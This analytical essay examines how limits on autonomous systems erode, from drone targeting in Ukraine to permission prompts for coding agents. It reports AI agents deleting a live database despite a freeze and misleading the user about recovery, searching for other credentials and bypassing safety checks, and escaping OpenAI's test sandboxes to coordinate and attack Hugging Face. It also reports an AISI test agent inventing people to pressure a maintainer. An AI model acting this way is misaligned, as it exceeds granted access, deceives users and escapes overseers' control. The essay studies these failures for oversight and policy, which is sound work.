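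But those success rates measure whether a drone struck its target, not whether the target was the right one. Bumblebee's sales pamphlet claims direct hits in over 70 percent of autonomous attacks, and a direct hit on a Ukrainian truck by mistake would count toward that figure. A good record in guidance does not justify letting the software identify targets, the task that made soldiers distrust it in the first place. To justify that, a unit would need to know how often the software picks the wrong person in the conditions where it will be used, including smoke, bad light and enemies trying to surrender. The 2024 test is hard to defend as an extension of a tested tool, because by Kokhanovskyy's account the drones were set to kill everything they saw.

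Human approval could also weaken without anyone removing the requirement. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that an operator is nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine. He argued that an operator who overrules it and is right changes nothing. Swarms would add to this pressure. Chivers watched pilots train with software that lets one person manage dozens of drones through launch, navigation and hovering. Pilots then took over individual drones for the attack. If one pilot also had to approve targets for dozens of drones at once, the approvals could become as brief as those that officers described in Gaza. The Cipher Brief warns that human approval may become a formality when there are more targets than any operator can review.

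Mako expects American commanders in a future war to start treating the removal of humans as a practical necessity before their superiors approve it. Snook's account of practical drift would predict the same in Ukraine, where hundreds of units adapt their own equipment. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will lead to targeting by humans being completely replaced.

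Ukrainians have a serious answer to this. Russia started the war, has at least four times as many people, and kills Ukrainians in their homes with missiles and long-range drones. Tsvok told the Associated Press in April, "It's about our survival". CSIS calls the plan to replace soldiers with machines an "existential necessity" for a country short of people. Every attack that a unit gives up to keep a limit may lead to Ukrainian deaths, and the foreigners who recommend the limit do not face that danger. Yurii, a doctor who now commands a drone platoon, told Chivers that if other countries were worried about such weapons, "they should have stopped the war early on".

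This is a strong argument for letting software fly drones through jamming, but a weaker one for letting it choose whom to kill, because Ukraine has other ways to protect its soldiers and defeat jamming. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones, all steered remotely by people. Fiber-optic cables keep pilots connected to their drones despite jamming, although they limit where the drones can go. The soldiers' own reason for keeping a human in the decision was that they did not want the software to kill them.

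If Russia sent swarms that no team of pilots could match, or learned to disrupt every kind of link between pilots and their drones, requiring human approval might lead to unbearable losses, and few governments would accept defeat to preserve it. The Ukrainian military could prepare for that now by recording how often its software and its pilots disagree about a target and which of them turns out to be right. If commanders then had to decide whether to relax the requirement, they could use this evidence about identification to keep human approval for the places and targets where the software was still often wrong.

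## Engineers' permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or changing files. A software engineer working with one may have to approve hundreds of actions a day, while a drone pilot approves one target per flight. Most of the actions the agent requests are harmless, like running a test. Occasionally one would destroy a company's data, and the request for it can look much like the others.

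### Who decides what an agent may do

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If an engineer tells it to fix a failing test, for example, the agent reads the code without asking, then stops and shows a command it proposes to run. The engineer can approve the command once, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

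Auto-approval lets an agent act without asking its user each time. It can cover a single tool that tidies up code, or everything the agent does. A rule can also be much broader than it looks. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had written rules to auto-approve certain commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes many of these rules as similarly broad. A quarter of sessions began in a mode that skips approval prompts altogether.

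Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with a plausible excuse. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

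| Who | What they control in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| The engineer | Approves single actions, writes rules that allow a kind of command, or skips the prompts |
| The employer | Can set the starting mode for all staff, or turn auto mode off |
| Anthropic | Sets the mode for people who have not chosen one, and lists actions that auto mode should never approve |
| Authors of shared instructions | Can tell the agent to go ahead without asking |

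A permission prompt is a technical lock on the agent, because a command does not run until someone approves it, but it is only a discretionary limit on an engineer who is free to turn the prompts off. As with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, the strength of the limit depends on who can release it.

In practice, individual engineers often decide how much freedom to give AI agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how freely they let agents work on 11 kinds of task. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their answers, while differences between tasks explained only 2.1 percent. Developers controlled security work only slightly more tightly than documentation.

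The vendor chooses the permission mode for every engineer who keeps the default settings. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that when auto mode first came out, a company on a Team plan could use it only with an administrator's approval. From August 14 it was the default for new sessions on Team and individual plans. Anthropic announced the decision and published its reasons, so this was not drift, but many engineers moved from one limit to another having done no more than read a notice.

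Outsiders can also loosen the limits through "skills", files of instructions that engineers share and that an agent loads when a task needs them. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million of these files and estimated that about one in 17 told the agent to work with less human oversight, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. About 70 percent of such instructions always applied. A skill cannot turn off a confirmation prompt that the software enforces, but it can cancel a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction, and the engineer who installs the skill may never read the line that does so.

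### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

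Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. Watching the agent could well be safer, because someone who follows the whole task may notice a misunderstanding that is hard to spot in a single command. Users seem to think harder about larger questions. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions.

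The other reading is that people get tired of the prompts and stop checking. Users approved 93 percent of permission requests according to the engineering article on auto mode, and 97 percent according to the August announcement, in which Anthropic suggested that many were clicking by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners, a third of whom said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One engineer interviewed for the study described having three hours to deliver some code and said, "I'm not going to read anything."

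A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. The interruption figures are also hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. These users may have been keener on automation from the start. The published rates are also averages for each group, so some experienced users might auto-approve everything without looking while others approve by hand and interrupt constantly.

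People's reasons for interrupting agents suggest that watching an agent does not replace approving its actions as a safeguard. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching seems to be good for keeping work on track but less suited to stopping a deletion that takes a second, particularly if the engineer is running several agents or is away.

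Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more freedom approved more actions without close review and used no more safeguards than others did. Developers who read the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without close review is often sensible. But developers on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action, which is hard to explain as good judgment.

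### Tests with dangerous requests

Experimenters can avoid the problem with approval rates by planting a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

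The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is unusually direct evidence of a discretionary limit eroding. Some of the decline may reflect which testers were still working by then, since Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so an engineer with a real database at stake would presumably do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

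In a smaller experiment, people did far better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of those seven actions. They had few requests to review, each described in plain language, and many were bad, which kept them alert. Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command in a long run of technical ones, which is closer to engineers' usual work.

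Yan also let one group write standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Participants could have set firm limits by choosing "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the agent was already at work, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 on the spot. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, much as new safety equipment can lead workers to drop older precautions.

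Checking more often doesn't help if people check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that they kept running tests and inspecting results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they caught the defects.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention runs out, so safety is greatest when software refers only some actions to a person. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose one of 200 requests is dangerous and could come at any point, and a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5 percent after that. A reviewer who sees all 200 has about an 8 percent chance of stopping the dangerous one. If a filter refers only ten requests to the reviewer, and includes the dangerous one 89 percent of the time,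 the chance rises to about 15 percent. It would be 89 percent if the filter blocked the requests it flagged instead of referring them.

These results make the change to auto-approval look less like the loss of a safeguard, because the safeguard had already stopped working for many engineers. An engineer who approves everything by reflex gives up little protection by turning off the prompts, and gains some by letting a good classifier decide. An engineer who reads each request has more to lose. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17 percent, and Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

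### What data would decide

None of these experiments compared approving each step with watching the agent and interrupting it. A vendor could do so by randomly assigning consenting users to one method or the other, planting dummy versions of dangerous commands in their normal work, and counting how many each group stopped before the command ran. If watching is better, that group should stop at least as many. Testing the same people again after 100 and 500 sessions would show whether either group starts to stop fewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes planting known errors, as well as tracking whether users disagree with an agent less over time. Tracking disagreement is the weaker measure, because people should disagree less with an agent that has improved.

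The timing of real interruptions would also help show whether engineers are overseeing their agents. An engineer who stops an agent just after it deletes a folder, rather than just before, has only discovered the deletion. Vendors could sort the interruptions they already record by whether they came before or after such an action.

Data on actual harm would be the best evidence, but the figures so far are inconclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and human approval was compared with a classifier rather than with another kind of human oversight. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because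 it says that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper from outside the vendors, compiles 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on auto-approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These counts don't measure the risk of auto-approval, because the number of people who use it without trouble is unknown. They do show that some approvals fail because users lack information, not because they are careless.

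### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build programs by describing them. He had spent nine days on an app for a database of business contacts, both hosted on Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a "code and action freeze". The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

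The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. When asked for an explanation, the agent produced text about having panicked. A language model can generate such an account whatever the real cause was, so the text is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

Lemkin had set the agent's permissions in words, but its actual access let it alter the live database while working on the development version of the app. Replit seems to have set that access, since it ran the platform and later changed the arrangement for its users. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame Lemkin or his instructions. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

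Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes Masad. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat but not change the code. Lemkin could have used such a mode for his freeze, which existed only as an instruction in his conversation with the agent.

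### Amazon's Kiro and the December outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, traced the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

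Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but the engineers had not required that in this case. Amazon replied that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has not said who or what granted those permissions, or whether the engineer had turned off Kiro's prompts.

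Amazon published a rebuttal calling the outage user error. It blamed a misconfigured role (the set of access rights attached to an account) and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The access rights would have allowed that, but the agent may still have contributed, because an engineer typing a command to delete a whole environment has at least one more chance to reconsider. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening, and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable".

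The newspaper's sources also said that another Amazon AI tool had caused an outage some months earlier. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and closely tracked their progress. Such a target is a form of operational pressure, but no one has shown that it influenced the engineer in December. Afterward, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training.

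### Words, attention and access rights

| Kind of limit | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated to the agent in words | Failed: the agent deleted data despite a freeze and an instruction to ask first | None reported |
| Enforced by the engineer's attention | Absent: no prompt held up the deletion until Lemkin approved it | Failed: by the employees' account, engineers let Kiro proceed without intervening or asking a colleague |
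| Enforced by access rights | Absent: the agent could reach the live database | Failed: the role allowed more than Amazon intended |
| Main control added later | Separate databases (access rights) | Mandatory peer review (a second person's attention) |

An agent's instructions are part of the text it works from, and nothing outside the model enforces them. They resemble written rules, but people at least know they can be punished for breaking a rule. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and carry on after she told it to stop.

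Access rights would have prevented both incidents, whatever the agent had planned and whether or not anyone was watching. But they work only if the agent has no other way in. In Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehavior, one agent that failed to log in to a service searched files for other credentials, and another repeated a blocked command with an option that skipped the safety check. An engineer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, but it kept working by another route, and he could not tell whether that route respected his refusals. Similar behavior has caused more serious trouble in AI companies' own tests.

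Strict access rights also slow engineers down when they need to change a live system in a hurry, as they sometimes do. Amazon's peer review still allows urgent changes, and a reviewer who sees a few access requests each day is better placed to judge each one than an engineer facing 50 prompts in an afternoon. Peer review could still erode in the same way if requests multiply. Only a fifth of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or checked a log of what their agents did, so most teams would have trouble noticing the erosion.

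## OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident and the limits on test systems

To find out how dangerous an AI model could be, a company has to let it try dangerous things. A filter that blocks hacking would also hide how well the model can hack, so testers switch it off. They rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep the model's commands from affecting anything outside. In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

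### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

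Staff from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

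Impossible tasks caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

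Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it. But the participants included over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. One agent held back because the action looked unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". The models' trained restraint worked much like a discretionary limit here, and pressure from other agents was often enough to override it.

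### Who set the limits

OpenAI has published much more about what the agents did than about who decided the conditions they worked under.

| Limit | During the test | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No direct internet access | In force, but agents got around it through a shared internal service | Not published; network rules varied with the work |
| No contact between agents | Intended, but the shared service did not keep agents apart | Not published |
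| Filters against hacking | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Not published; standard practice in OpenAI's hacking tests |
| Instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products | Not applied | Not published |
| Stopping or restarting the test | On-call staff let it run in June; OpenAI restarted it on July 7 | No person or post named |

Switching off the filters was therefore an established practice, and no tester had to make that decision for this run. OpenAI has not said whether a written policy required it, or whether a tester could have kept a filter on. METR could not answer these questions because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's response.

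Leaving out the product instructions seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public product's instructions and software. Those instructions might also make a model hold back on its assigned target, which would spoil the test, but OpenAI has not published the size of that effect.

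The block on internet access was a technical lock, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox behind it. The agents got past the block by finding previously unknown flaws, and they could read each other's findings on the board. In 1962, Jerome Wiesner foresaw a similar weakness in nuclear locks, which he expected to stop one deranged person more reliably than an organized group.

### The decision not to stop

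OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On July 4 the agents' activity crashed that service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, blocked the known flaw, rebuilt it and told its developer. Tests resumed on July 7. The agents had a new message board by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

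The advice of June 27 is the clearest published sign of a discretionary limit. Staff could have recommended stopping the run and chose not to. OpenAI has not said what guidance the staff had, whether the researchers were free to ignore their advice, or whether anyone worried about delay. METR reports only that "OpenAI gave approval" for the restart. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether operational pressure influenced either decision. OpenAI did report significant costs and delays to its research when it paused some of its training after the incident.

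These events resemble the 1994 helicopter shootdown more than the Challenger launch, because different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened. One team had seen a message board in May and responders had identified one in June, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about it. They fixed the flaw they knew about and restarted a test with many impossible tasks, using agents that had already learned to cooperate in secret.

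OpenAI's monitoring of its agents had gaps at the time. The company now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. This applies to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

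That last rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause a run. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Responders must still judge whether an alert is false, however, and those who get many false alarms may start dismissing them by reflex, as engineers do with permission prompts. OpenAI is working on shutdowns that need no human response. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

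### The UK institute's test

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. It ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

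AISI has said openly that it turned on internet access itself, so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also had the developers' hacking filters switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI allow AISI to have this technical safeguard removed because it is a trusted testing partner.

In its account of the test, OpenAI says AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. Clearer instructions might not have stopped the agents from overstepping, because AISI found that they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the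 task as intended.

AISI considered open internet access a reasonable risk with earlier models, but it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In Rasmussen's model, working practice moves toward a safety boundary, whereas AISI's practice stayed the same and the boundary moved toward it, much as it did when Krasnovsky lowered the cap in a software test. Checking whether AISI was following its usual procedure would therefore not have revealed the problem.

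AISI ended all the runs within an hour of discovering what the agents were doing, and it has found no resulting harm in the outside world. The project's maintainer deserves part of the credit for refusing the malicious code despite the pressure. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Both people used good judgment, but AISI noted that the margin had been narrow and had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

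The institute is now adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Its testers also have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. The protection this gives will depend on who approves the requests, which AISI did not specify when it announced the change. If the team that wants the test result can approve its own request, the limit will still be discretionary.

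### Are AI companies drifting?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies may be prone to failure because of how they are organized, however capable their models become. Drawing on Vaughan, Dekker and others, they identify four mechanisms behind earlier disasters and find all four in the AI industry. The July incidents support some of these claims better than others.

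| Mechanism | Main historical example | Claim about AI companies | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger | Competition forces those who urge caution to prove their case | None published |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger | Each release without a disaster makes stricter standards harder to argue for | AISI relied too long on a judgment made for weaker models |
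| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labor keeps warnings from people who could act | Three Mile Island nuclear accident | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases | OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the leaders of its July response |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests | OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, but there is no sign of stronger oversight before that |

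Barkett and colleagues' most important claim is that a company can follow every safety procedure and still drift toward disaster. For example, Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down, and during development Boeing gave it more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was judged acceptable in an assessment. Boeing employees acting for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the certification work. Alaska Airlines also had approval each time it lengthened a maintenance interval. If companies can drift while following the rules, more rules alone will not help, so Barkett and colleagues want the power to halt a release to lie outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to ship.

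OpenAI's incident partly fits this claim. As far as is publicly known, no employee broke a rule by turning off the filters, letting the run continue in June or restarting it in July. But there may have been few rules to break, since OpenAI is only now specifying who makes these decisions. The incident is therefore better evidence that procedures were missing than that thorough procedures had drifted.

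The historical argument has a larger weakness. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them fully, and such investigations usually follow disasters. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure". Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies are heading for a disaster and that all 50 show the four mechanisms. If 800 of the other 950 also show them, finding them in a company raises its estimated risk only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. If only 200 of the others do, the estimate rises to 20 percent. We can't tell from three disasters which figure is closer to the truth.

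Barkett and colleagues also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues, which found these dynamics in every industry it covered. This is limited evidence of how widespread they are, because the reviewers searched for papers about normalization of deviance and were unlikely to find many organizations without it.

A better argument for worrying about false assurance is that a clean record is weak evidence of safety if failures go unnoticed. The careful engineer in the worked example learned of every harm immediately, but AI testers have missed several. On July 30, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search had overlooked some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. For about seven months, anyone counting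 harmless tests would have included that one.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the changes they see at AI companies could be signs of learning instead of drift. They propose telling the two apart by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are drifting. The changes at OpenAI and AISI after July look like learning, but Cook and Rasmussen would expect any painful public accident to make organizations more cautious for a while. A harder test will be whether the changes last when a rival releases a stronger model and no recent incident justifies the extra caution.

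### Legal consequences

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices.

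The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

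Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals should have led to a faster response, but said it was judging in hindsight. Because almost any accident looks foreseeable afterward, California's better evidence is what employees knew at the time, especially on June 27, when the run continued even though responders had already identified the message board. The case could reveal internal documents showing who approved the restart and whether anyone objected. A court order would also be a written rule that OpenAI could not lift on its own.

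The European Commission could also act under the European Union's AI Act, which since August has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. That exemption may cover the internal tests from which these agents escaped. If so, the Commission could regulate a model only after it reached the European market.

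## Limits that depend on a company's leaders

Before a company releases an AI model, the main limits on how it builds the model are often promises its own leaders have published. Publishing a limit helps because staff, customers and reporters can see when it changes. But the leaders can usually withdraw the promise, so the limit still depends on their judgment.

### Best to make, costly to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why such promises are hard to believe. In one of their examples, a government that wants no one to live on a flood plain should announce that it will never build flood defenses there. But once people have built houses anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce but no longer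 the best when the time comes to carry it out.

A safety promise can work the same way. Suppose a company promises to stop training a model if it fails a test for dangerous abilities. If people believe the promise, it brings the company $10 million worth of goodwill from customers, recruits and regulators. The chance of a failed test is 20 percent, and stopping would then cost $30 million. The expected cost is $6 million, so the promise is worth making. But once the model fails, the company already has the goodwill, and stopping costs the full $30 million. A leader who considers only the money still at stake will continue training. Outsiders who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the company won't get the goodwill.

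The careful engineer in the earlier example dropped a limit after a run of harmless exceptions. Here the leader has learned nothing beyond what the company allowed for when it made the promise.

A penalty of more than $30 million for breaking the promise would solve the problem, and the company would be better off for having accepted it. The penalty could be a loss of reputation, as Robert Barro and David Gordon argued in 1983 about central banks. If breaking its word would cost the company $10 million of goodwill in each of the next four years, it should stop as promised. But reputation is a weaker restraint on leaders who think the next year or two will decide which company wins.

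### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of employees had protested against Google's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyze drone video for the Pentagon, and the company had just decided not to renew that contract. Pichai still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

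Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons. In July the Pentagon awarded Google one of four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

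The history fits the flood-plain argument fairly well. The pledge helped to calm a staff revolt in 2018, and keeping it became more expensive as military demand for AI grew. Pichai was still in charge when Google dropped the limit he had announced, whereas in Afghanistan the limits changed with the commander. But Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and an executive who opposed weapons work in 2018 could sincerely have come to think democracies needed it. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Employees who had joined Google because of the pledge had no obvious way to make the company keep it.

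### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic received one of the other three contracts in July 2025. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

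That fall the Pentagon demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI had made possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

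At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic told the court that these measures, if they took effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

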